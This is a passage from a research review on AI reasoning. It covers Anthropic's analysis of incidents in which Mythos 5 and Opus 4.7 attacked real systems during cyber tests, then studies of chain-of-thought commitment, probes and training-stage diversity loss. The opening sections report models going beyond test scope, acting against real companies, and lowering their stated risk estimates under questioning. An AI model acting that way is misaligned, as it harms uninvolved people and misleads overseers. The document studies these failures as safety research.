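Trust doesn't explain Opus 4.7's behavior, however, because the model stated in its reasoning that the website was real. It assumed that the company was taking part in the exercise, although its instructions didn't state this. When asked whether it had permission, it answered yes 75 percent of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always answered that the permission did not cover them.

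A separate case also suggests that the configuration mistake does not explain everything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately switched on internet access. Mythos 5 still went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

Another possible explanation is that the models failed to weigh contrary evidence. The mistake about the date supports this, as does the difference between what the models wrote during the incidents and what their copies said about the same outputs. But if this were the whole problem, a model that came to think a system might be real should have become less willing to attack it.

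Anthropic checked this by editing the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and letting it continue. When the transcript contained stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

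Mythos 5's apparent indifference to whether the systems were real had a limit. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. It behaved as if it needed near certainty that a system was real before it would stop, when it should have needed near certainty that the system was simulated before it attacked.

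Mythos 5's own recent actions also seem to have made it more likely to continue. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40 percent when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Laban and Hayashi's staged conversations and the copied steps in the laboratory study suggest the same effect.

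Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of evidence, namely signs that access was forbidden. It acted against the real website in 69 percent of unedited replays, and in 67 percent when Anthropic added a record showing that the company had existed for years. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23 percent, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A direct prohibition in the instructions cut it to zero. For this model, the important competing explanations were that the company was real and taking part, or that it was real and unrelated. The model hardly ever raised the second one unprompted.

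Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of them the tools produced text suggesting the environment was real. This might mean the model had doubts it didn't write down. The tools' output can also be false, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

### Anthropic's judgment and its critics

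In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September it had changed its mind, and it now attributes them to biased reasoning and to recklessness, meaning a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. Anthropic considers the incidents serious but not a new kind of misalignment, since it found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight.

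Some outsiders put more of the blame on the people running the tests. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in this summer's incidents at several organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the problem is the supply chain for evaluations, because the same outside partner built all four tests. Both may well be right about how to prevent the damage, but neither explains why a model would take the correct date as proof of a simulation.

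Anthropic looked for the cause in the models' training and found no single one. Many of the training environments really are simulations, so the models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Anthropic flagged milder biased reasoning in 3.4 percent of Mythos 5's early reinforcement learning episodes and 2.0 percent of the late ones, which is some evidence that the rewards weren't steadily reinforcing it.

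Anthropic does think it made one mistake, which was to leave out of Mythos 5's final training some environments in which the task is impossible and only accepting failure earns a reward. A version it later trained from the same midpoint, with more environments of this kind, averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. The missing environments may not be the only reason for Mythos 5's behaviour, because the final training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Penalising questions is close to rewarding decisiveness, but Anthropic doesn't report the penalty's effect separately.

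Newer models did better in a simulated version of the test. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had concluded, correctly in this case, that at least part of its surroundings was fake. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognise tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

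Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which trained the models, chose the experiments, and relied heavily on other models to grade the results. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its reading of that incident, and it has signed an agreement with the independent evaluator METR to investigate all four incidents. The September account is harsher on the models than the July one, which makes deliberate leniency less likely.

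The investigators also found the incidents by searching for harm, so these four cases can't show how often a model in this position notices the mistake and stops. The replays are better evidence about causes, because they show what the model does after one thing is changed. But most begin well into a run, after the model has already taken many questionable steps. A single run can be misleading. The research model stopped by itself after recognising a real company, and Anthropic took this as an encouraging sign in July. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

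### When the likelier hypothesis is the wrong one to act on

As with a risky diagnosis, a model can judge the probabilities correctly and still be wrong to act on the likelier hypothesis. As an illustration, suppose that attacking a system gains 1 if the system is simulated and costs 100 if it is real and off limits, while stopping gains and costs nothing. If r is the probability that the system is real and off limits, then:

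expected value of acting = (1 − r) × 1 − r × 100 = 1 − 101r

This is positive only when r is below 1/101, or about 1 percent.

| Probability of "real" | Likelier hypothesis | Expected value of acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Simulated | +0.50 |
| 1% | Simulated | −0.01 |
| 2% | Simulated | −1.02 |
| 5% | Simulated | −4.05 |
| 25% | Simulated | −24.25 |

Anthropic once asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5 percent. That made a simulation 19 times as likely as a real target, but acting was still wrong given the stakes. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead, the model called the 5 percent a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 to 2 percent or less, although it had received no new evidence. Even a 2 percent chance that the target was real would be too high to justify going ahead. In other exchanges where the model had admitted some chance of real harm,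 the same challenge made it withdraw the admission 56 percent of the time and stop or scale back only 7 percent of the time.

Mythos 5 also argued that its next step was only to register an account. This is a fair point in principle, because more doubt is acceptable when a step would do little damage to a real system. If the harm were 1 instead of 100, acting would be worthwhile up to a 50 percent probability that the system was real. However, the model then published the package without ever systematically testing whether its internet was real.

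When asked what the website was, Opus 4.7 gave an average probability of 25 percent that it belonged to a real company unrelated to the exercise.

The threshold depends on the values assumed for the stakes. If the harm were set at 10, the threshold would be about 9 percent, and Mythos 5 could have acted on the 5 percent it first stated. But the benefit of succeeding in a test is small compared with the harm of breaking into an uninvolved company, so any reasonable values seem to put the threshold well below 50 percent.

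A rough calculation shows how early a model can cross that threshold. In July, Anthropic reported that models had attacked real systems in six of the 141,006 runs where internet access had been possible, or about one in 23,500. Counting runs that reached the internet harmlessly would raise that figure. If a model started with this probability that its environment was real, and each independent observation was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, Bayes' rule implies that it would need 15 observations before "real" became the likelier hypothesis, but only eight before attacking became wrong. Observations of one network aren't truly independent, so both numbers would be higher in practice, but attacking would still become wrong after far fewer observations than it would take to make "real" likelier.

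A model that attacks only when the probability of "real" is below 1 percent can still be useful for security tests if it checks the system first. Without a check, it could rarely be sure enough to attack anything. Suppose the probability of "real" is 5 percent, and a check always recognises a simulation and catches nine out of ten real systems. If the check indicates a simulation, the probability of "real" drops to about 0.5 percent, and the model can go ahead.

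Test designers can also make it easier for a model to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the testing software kept it running. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working command for ending an impossible task and a promise of no penalty for using it. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of losing its target.

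## When a chain of thought settles on its answer

Anthropic paused Mythos 5 partway through its run and asked what it believed. Researchers can do much the same within a single chain of thought. The text alone doesn't reliably show when a model settles on an answer. AbductionBench's analysis recorded when an answer first appeared in the text, but the model may settle on it well before or well after that point.

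One method for finding when a chain of thought settles on its answer is forced answering. Researchers cut the reasoning off after some sentence, add words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and measure the probability the model gives each possible answer. The other method uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, on many examples to predict something from those numbers, usually the model's final answer. Forced answering may push a model into an answer it wouldn't have given yet. A probe doesn't interfere with the reasoning, but it uses anything in the activations that helps it predict, so an accurate prediction doesn't necessarily mean the model has already decided.

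### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B to give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning. The tasks were logic puzzles, graduate-level science questions and two sets of competition mathematics problems. The researchers left out any attempt where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning.

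Suppose a model gives its eventual answer a probability of 0.10 before it starts reasoning, then 0.15, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.90 after each of four sentences. The third sentence is the "commitment boundary" because it raises the probability most. Sudden jumps like this were typical. On MATH-500, the easier of the two mathematics sets, gpt-oss-20b's largest rise was usually more than four times its second largest. Gemma often reached its boundary after 13 to 23 percent of the text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent, depending on the task.

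The forced answer hardly changed after the boundary, although the models kept hedging and rechecking. Sentences beginning with "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it.

An earlier experiment resampled the rest of the reasoning from many points in the chain of thought and found that models settled gradually. The two results may be compatible, because averaging many runs that each settle suddenly at a different point produces a gradual curve.

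The boundary is partly set in hindsight, however. If a model gives a confident answer and later changes it, the first answer counts as a "mid-guess" and the boundary usually falls later. In about 41 percent of gpt-oss-20b's attempts at MATH-500, the model abandoned at least one confident guess. The text after the boundary is therefore what remains once the model has stopped revising its answer. That text may still be useful. For example, an engineer who blames a release for failures learns something by withdrawing it and seeing the failures stop, even though the diagnosis stays the same.

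Scalena and colleagues tested the later text more directly by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. The model kept its answer in 61 percent of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers up to the boundary, and in 95 percent when they changed a fifth of those after it. The comparison is uneven because in the first condition they also deleted everything after the boundary, so the model had no further reasoning in which to detect the errors. Changing half of the later numbers altered the answer in 28 percent of runs, so the later text still had some influence.

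The researchers also trained probes to detect the boundary as the model wrote, so that software could stop the model there. The table shows how well this worked on MATH-500.

| Model | Typical share of text saved (%) | Probe fired too early (%) | Probe never fired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 35 | 6 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 55 | 16 | 25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 48 | 2 | 0 |

The study's headline reduction of up to 55 percent in text is a best case, and stopping early lowers accuracy. With gpt-oss-20b, stopping at the probe's first signal cut the text by 39 percent on average and kept 89 percent of the original accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row cut the text by 26 percent and kept 98 percent of the accuracy.

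### Early or premature?

Settling early is premature only if further reasoning has a real chance of improving the answer. On an easy question, further reasoning usually has little chance of doing so, and settling early is efficient.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared how DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B reason on easy and hard questions. The easy ones came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that mostly tests recall, and the hard ones from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MMLU, a probe could often predict the final answer from the start, long before another model could predict it from the written reasoning. On GPQA, the probe's accuracy began near chance and rose at about the same rate as the other model's, so the reasoning there seems to have helped produce the answer.

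When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 had an answer from the outset, with a probe confidence above 90 percent. It still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe first favoured an answer that was right only for an older version of the language. The model then identified the difference between versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed. Such changes were about twice as common, per step, in responses where the probe wasn't highly confident throughout than in those where it was.

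Stopping R1 once the probe reached 95 percent confidence shortened its text on MMLU by 68 percent and kept 97 percent of its accuracy, so most of those early answers were not premature. Early stopping worked less well on the logic puzzles in Scalena and colleagues' study, where it shortened gpt-oss-20b's text by only 6 percent but lowered its accuracy from 97 to 86 percent.

The two studies disagree about what determines the timing. Boppana and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the question, while Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more. The studies may disagree because of how questions were selected, since leaving out those a model can answer without reasoning removes many of the easy ones.

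*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) provides a clearer candidate for premature commitment. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, although the car has to be there. Allowing it to reason at length barely helped. In one run, it wrote "if the car is already parked near the car wash, maybe..." and moved on without working out where the car was. But a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model decided early. A model that never grasped the importance of the car's location would also recommend walking, so the error may come from missing that consideration rather than failing to weigh it.

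Surveys of many models don't settle the matter either. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine models on seven benchmarks. At each reasoning step, they checked whether the model's internal layers already gave the correct answer a substantial probability and whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9 percent of steps, and 58 percent of the mismatches they classified occurred when the internal signal had stopped changing. Because they tracked only the correct answer, their method can't detect a model that has settled early on a wrong one.

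Li and colleagues also compared three Qwen2.5 models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. With this training, agreement between the internal signal and the text stayed nearly the same for the smallest model, rose from 50 to 56 percent for the middle one, and fell from 66 to 56 percent for the largest. These results give no consistent evidence that reasoning training makes models settle on an answer before their text shows it.

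### Decisions before the first word

Some answers are predictable before the model has written anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B choose between calling a software tool and responding without one. They trained probes to predict the choice from the activations just before the first word of reasoning. Given one case where the model went on to call a tool and one where it didn't, the probes identified which was which more than 90 percent of the time. Their predictions matched the decision at the end of the reasoning in over 80 percent of cases.

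The researchers then altered the activations by adding or subtracting a multiple of the average difference between cases with and without a tool call. This flipped between 7 and 79 percent of behaviours, depending on the model and benchmark. Altering the activations along an unrelated direction flipped none.

In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. With altered activations, it argued that the user must want the volume set, and set it to 100. On one benchmark, two judge models gave the same classification to 58 cases where the alteration had caused Qwen3-4B to call a tool. In 53 of them, Qwen3-4B had invented facts or intentions to justify the call.

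*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found something similar with yes-or-no questions and smaller, older models. After one such alteration, a model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The probes did well on most tasks but noticeably worse on logical deduction, the task where reasoning generally improved accuracy most.

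These experiments show that the activations influence the decision, but they are weaker evidence that the model had decided in advance. Both teams kept altering the activations while the model wrote its reasoning, so the change could have worked by changing each step of the reasoning. An early answer also isn't necessarily final. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, the answer usually stayed the same, but on questions about anachronisms, misleading reasoning reversed more than half of the correct answers in every model. Whether a tool fits a request is often obvious from the request itself, whereas choosing between explanations of ambiguous evidence may be more like logical deduction.

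### What a probe reads

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) raise a more basic objection in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. A model that weighs several suspects has to write their names, and just before it writes each name, its activations must contain whatever is needed to produce it. A probe may therefore detect the next name rather than the suspect the model has settled on.

To separate the two, Han and colleagues used puzzles with several candidate answers and looked at the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, at a point where it hadn't yet named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another of the same type to predict the final answer. They then compared how far each exceeded chance:

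gap = (accuracy on next candidate − chance) − (accuracy on final answer − chance)

For Qwen3.5-4B, this was (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186), or about 0.70. The chance levels differ because the next candidate is always wrong, which leaves one fewer to guess from. The probe for the final answer did badly until just before that answer first appeared in the conclusion. Its accuracy rose from 18 percent at sixteen tokens before the answer to 39 percent at four tokens and 86 percent at one token.

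The result reversed when Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions. The table shows how many percentage points each probe scored above its baseline.

| Model and task | Next candidate | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, candidate puzzles | 73 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, candidate puzzles | 62 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 23 | 63 |

On MMLU, the probe could predict the final answer even before the reasoning had mentioned any option. When Qwen3-8B went on to answer wrongly, the probe predicted that wrong answer 80 percent of the time and the correct one only 12 percent, so it was tracking the model's eventual answer rather than the correct one. Han and colleagues can't say why the result reversed, because the model, task, probe and positions all changed, and their attempt at a matched comparison failed.

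Their objection shows that a probe in the middle of a chain of thought needs this control, but not that early decisions are an illusion. The puzzles require several steps, and a probe at the end of the prompt did no better than chance, so the model had probably not decided anything by then. The objection is also weaker against Esakkiraja and colleagues, whose probe read the activations long before the model acted. That probe might instead have detected whether the available tools suited the request, which is a fact about the question rather than the model's decision. Forced answering uses no trained probe, so the objection mostly doesn't apply to Scalena and colleagues' main finding.

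Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, also avoid relying on a probe. They had Qwen3-4B answer simple arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and calculated its preference from its own probabilities at every token:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A δ of 2 means that "yes" has 88 percent of the combined probability of the two answers. The preference typically settled 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared, in responses where the answer came after about 37 to 54 tokens. It also settled early in eight cases where the answer was wrong. Altering the activations shifted δ but didn't reliably change what the model wrote, so even a stable preference may not control the answer.

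### Switching too often

A model can also abandon a good idea too soon. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) calls this "underthinking" and cites a QwQ-32B-Preview solution with 25 separate lines of thought. The models it studied switched between ideas more often in wrong answers than in right ones on every test set. *SmartSwitch* (2025) found that hasty switching became more common as problems got harder, but noted that switching is not a problem in itself.

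Hard problems could explain both the switching and the wrong answers, since it is reasonable to try something else when an approach isn't working. Whether a particular switch was a mistake depends on where the abandoned idea would have led. To test this, *SteadyThought* (2026) returns to the point of a switch and makes the model follow its previous line of thought to a final answer. It then trains the model to continue with promising ideas while still allowing it to drop others.

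Dropping a hypothesis without evidence against it is as much an error as keeping one despite such evidence. In the category game, the stronger models sometimes lost because they found the right category and then dropped it. But frequent switching in the text doesn't mean that a model's internal confidence is changing. On the "New World Order" question, R1 went through the options three times while its internal confidence stayed the same.

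### Rivals the text doesn't mention

A model that writes about only one explanation might still represent others internally. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that models often run several reasoning pathways in parallel, for example guessing an answer directly from the question while also working through the steps. But these are different routes to an answer rather than rival explanations of the evidence.

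Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain on the right side of her upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, and named that condition as the likely cause. Internally, it also represented gallbladder or bile duct disease, which its answer didn't mention. When the researchers suppressed its representation of pre-eclampsia, it instead suggested asking about a loss of appetite, which fits gallbladder or bile duct disease. The model therefore had a second diagnosis available that could determine its answer. This is a single case, though, and the symptoms were textbook ones.

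Jo's car-wash experiment offers a weaker hint. Jo used a second model to answer questions about the first model's activations. In five of six runs that ended correctly with "drive", the second model reported "walk" just before the answer appeared. That could mean the wrong answer was still active while the first model was writing the right one. But when Jo asked an open question instead of offering a choice between "walk" and "drive", the second model identified the answer in only 2 of 16 runs, even when the activations included the answer itself.

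An exploratory test by Han and colleagues gives a reason for caution about all such readings. They replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The model then wrote the other name 70 percent of the time, but its final answer almost never changed. A candidate can be active inside a model simply because the model is about to mention it. To show that a model is weighing a rival candidate, researchers would need to find that candidate in the activations at points where the text isn't about to name it, and show that evidence for or against it changes how strongly the model represents it.

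## Diversity lost across the training stages of Olmo 3

Many of the comparisons so far between models trained to reason and other models are weak because the models also differ in many other ways. Following one model through its training is more informative, but few developers publish the intermediate versions. The Allen Institute for AI publishes them for its Olmo 3 family, which is described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured output diversity in 13 of these versions, each with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

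All the versions derive from the same base model, by three paths. The Think path trains the model to write a chain of thought before it answers. It starts with SFT on about 2.3 million example responses from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO and RLVR. The Instruct path starts from the Think model after SFT and uses the same three methods to produce a model that answers directly. Its SFT examples contain no reasoning and come from more sources, including several GPT models. The six RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO and learn by reinforcement learning alone.

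The researchers tested all 13 versions on 15 tasks. Three involve summarising, three programming and three mathematics. The others cover questions that invite common misconceptions, following instructions (two tasks), story writing, and conversations with users (two tasks), some of them about contested values.

### Sixteen answers to one prompt

For each prompt, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers and removed any chain of thought. Another model then turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The cosine of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. Semantic diversity is one minus the average cosine over all pairs of answers:

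diversity = 1 − ( sum of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs ) / number of pairs

Suppose eight of 16 answers name the release as the cause of the website failure and the other eight name the database. Suppose also that answers naming the same cause are identical, and that the cosine between answers naming different causes is 0.4. Of the 120 pairs of answers, 64 then differ by 0.6 and the rest are identical, so the diversity is 64 × 0.6 / 120 = 0.32. If 15 answers named the release and one named the database, it would be 0.075. Average diversity over the 15 tasks was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the final Think model and 0.11 for the final Instruct model.

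However, the score measures how much the answers differ from one another, not how many explanations each one discusses. Sixteen answers that all name the release as the cause in different words could also score 0.32, while a model that gave the same answer every time, with a probability for each of the three causes, would score zero.

### Which stage removed the most

The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

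| Path | SFT | DPO | RL | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

On the Think path, nearly all the loss of diversity came from imitating examples, and reinforcement learning restored a little of what was lost. One would expect the opposite if rewarding correct final answers were the main cause of narrowing.

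Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the paths largely to the training data. Two teachers with similar habits cover only a small part of the possible answers, and a model that imitates them learns to stay within that part. The Instruct path is stronger evidence for this than its −38 alone would indicate, because its SFT stage began with a model that had already lost 62 percent, and the broader examples restored some diversity. DPO then removed more than it had on the Think path, probably because there was more left to remove.

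Nobody varied the number of teachers while keeping everything else fixed. The Instruct examples also leave out the reasoning and add requests to software tools. Retraining a model that has lost diversity may itself restore some of it. The two training paths end with almost the same level of diversity, and Karouzos and colleagues accept that the data may determine when diversity disappears more than how much of it survives.

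The averages also hide a large loss from reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the Instruct model lost 39 percent at SFT, regained 21 percent at DPO and lost 37 percent at the RL stage. The Think model lost almost nothing at that stage, but it had only about 30 percent of the original diversity left by then. Reinforcement learning comes last on both paths, so its small average effect may partly reflect how little the earlier stages had left. (The paper calls the 37 percent the largest loss at any single stage outside SFT. It is the largest at an RL stage, but DPO removed more from the Instruct model on several other tasks.)

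The RL-Zero models avoid this problem because no other post-training comes first. But most of them hardly improved on the base model, solving 50 to 61 percent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 93 percent for the final Think model. Training that changed accuracy so little may have changed little else. The exception is a version trained longer on programming, which solved 67 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test on which the base model did very badly. Its overall diversity on that test was slightly higher than the base model's. This is one model on one task, but it suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model much more accurate without making its answers more alike overall.

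### Answering without the chain of thought

Only the Think models write out their reasoning before answering, so the reasoning text might make their answers alike. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section, which made the models answer directly. On GSM8K, the final model's diversity barely changed, from 0.051 to 0.052, while its accuracy fell by 18 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that users can't undo it by switching the reasoning off.

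Turning off the Think model's reasoning does not seem to have restored diversity on most of the tasks, but the paper's claim that diversity did not recover on any of them is too strong. On summaries of Reddit posts, diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also rose on both sets of news articles. However, the summaries got worse. A judge model preferred the Reddit summaries to the reference summaries 38 percent of the time with reasoning and 12.5 percent of the time without it. Much of the recovered diversity may therefore consist of bad summaries.

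The test also covers only the final answers. If a model considered three explanations in its chain of thought but reached the same conclusion all 16 times, this measure would show no diversity.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer solutions

A model's answers become less diverse when it stops making mistakes, and that loss of diversity is not a problem. To separate it from a loss of good answers, Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers and calculated diversity both for all 16 answers and for only the correct ones. The table shows the results for GSM8K.

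| Model | Accuracy (%) | Diversity, all answers | Diversity, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 52 | 0.172 | 0.135 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 73 | 0.105 | 0.098 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 77 | 0.141 | 0.137 |
| Instruct, after RL | 80 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Think, final | 93 | 0.051 | 0.050 |

Between the base model and the final Think model, diversity fell by 0.121 over all answers and by 0.085 among the correct ones. By this calculation, about 70 percent of the loss was real narrowing and the rest came from removing mistakes. The paper reports slightly lower shares for mathematics, at 57 to 64 percent, compared with 83 percent for a test of following instructions and less than 10 percent for HumanEval. The HumanEval figure is uncertain because the base model solved few of those problems, which left few correct programs to compare.

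During the Instruct model's RL stage, accuracy rose by only three points, but diversity among the correct answers fell by almost half, so removing mistakes can't explain the loss. Correct answers to an arithmetic problem all end in the same number, so the lost diversity was in wording or method.

This kind of narrowing reduces the benefit of sampling several answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4, because the Think model's answers were nearly all the same. Karouzos and colleagues also suggest that narrowing amplifies errors when the favoured answer is wrong, citing the fact that voting lowered accuracy on the questions about misconceptions. But accuracy fell by 1.4 points for the base model, 1.7 for the final Think model and 0.1 for the final Instruct model, so the drop isn't clearly linked to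 how narrow the model had become.

Separating right answers from wrong ones would not work for rival explanations, because at most one of them is true. Suppose the evidence gives the release a 0.71 probability of being the cause, and training raises the share of a model's answers that name it from 71 to 100 percent. Whenever the release was the cause, the calculation would count this change as removing mistakes, even though the model no longer mentions causes that the evidence had not ruled out.

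### The case against reinforcement learning

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim that reinforcement learning narrows models, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A large k gives even rare solutions a good chance of appearing, as with repeated sampling of explanations.

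Suppose a base model solves one problem 10 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90 percent of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 6 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

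Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Making the trained model's sampling as random as the base model's did not close the gap, so reduced randomness can't be the whole cause.

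Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's reasoning, increased the number of problems a model could solve. This is compatible with the Olmo 3 results, where that kind of training removed the most diversity, because answers can become more similar while the model solves more problems. After SFT, the Think model's answers to geometry problems were much more alike than the base model's, yet it solved 60 percent of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 50 percent for the base model. Sixteen attempts may be too few, however, to reveal the reversal that Yue and colleagues saw.

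### Replies from 2026

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the loss of diversity comes from how long training continues and on which problems. In their setup, the model attempts each problem eight times per round. If one attempt succeeds, the success rate is probably near one in eight, and at that rate 256 attempts are almost certain to include a success. Further training on that problem can't expand the set of problems the model can solve, but it still shifts probability towards the solutions the model already prefers.

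Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, average success on two harder tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent with one attempt, and fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent with 256 attempts. When the researchers trained the model only on problems it had failed all eight times, it outperformed the base model on difficult tests with 256 attempts. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow a model, although it comes from one small model and one set of training problems.

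Chance can also eliminate a correct solution. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) reports a simulation in which two kinds of correct answer earned the same reward. Each training step used only 8 to 32 samples, and whichever kind happened to come up more often got more reinforcement. In 832 of 900 runs, one kind became so rare that a step would include less than one example of it on average. It recovered within the next 200 steps in only 2.6 percent of those runs. If real training works like this, a rare but correct explanation could disappear without any evidence against it.

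Reinforcement learning also appears to have reduced diversity in another test. *BODHI* (2026), which tests whether models explore different lines of inference, compared a model trained by reinforcement learning with a distilled one. The model trained by reinforcement learning was more accurate at first, but the distilled model did about 60 percent better once the researchers blocked invalid moves. This suggests that reinforcement learning had reduced the variety of valid moves as well as removing invalid ones.

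Much of the narrowing may be unnecessary. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that 16 responses from a trained model had 3.2 different openings on average, compared with 15.6 for its base model. The researchers then sampled from the base model but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4 percent of positions. This recovered 90.5 percent of the accuracy gain from training, kept more diversity, and solved more problems in 256 attempts than the trained model.

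The stages also affect one another. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) found that too much SFT can leave a model whose attempts at a problem are nearly identical, which gives reinforcement learning little variation to select from. That fits the Think path, where the RL stage had little diversity left to remove. Which stage narrows a model may therefore depend on the examples it has imitated, how varied its attempts still are, and how long the rewards keep reinforcing solutions it already knows.

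*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes the claim most relevant to abduction. It argues that reinforcement learning helps when a model's most common answer is correct and does harm when the model gives the correct answer only rarely. The correct diagnosis would often be such a rare answer when an unusual disease has familiar symptoms, but the paper's evidence comes from problems with checkable solutions, not from diagnosis.

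### From varied answers to rival explanations

None of the 15 tasks in the Olmo 3 study involves explaining ambiguous evidence. The percentages also may not apply to today's leading models, because all the versions studied have 7 billion parameters and come from one developer, and leading models go through far more elaborate training.

Another of the study's measures comes a little closer to showing whether answers compete with each other. A classifier judged whether pairs of answers implied or contradicted each other, with a score above 1 meaning that contradictions outweighed implications. On PRISM, the conversations that include contested values, the final Think model had lost 78 percent of the base model's semantic diversity, but its contradiction score had fallen only from 1.09 to 1.04. Its answers had become much more alike in overall meaning but still disagreed on balance. The Instruct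 model's score fell to 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the disagreement among the Think model's answers reflects different points of view or inconsistency.

The Olmo 3 versions are public, so researchers could test this more directly. They could give each version the HypoSpace problems, for which a program can list every valid explanation, and count how many of those explanations the model still produces after each stage of training.

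## Rewards for one answer, several answers or no answer

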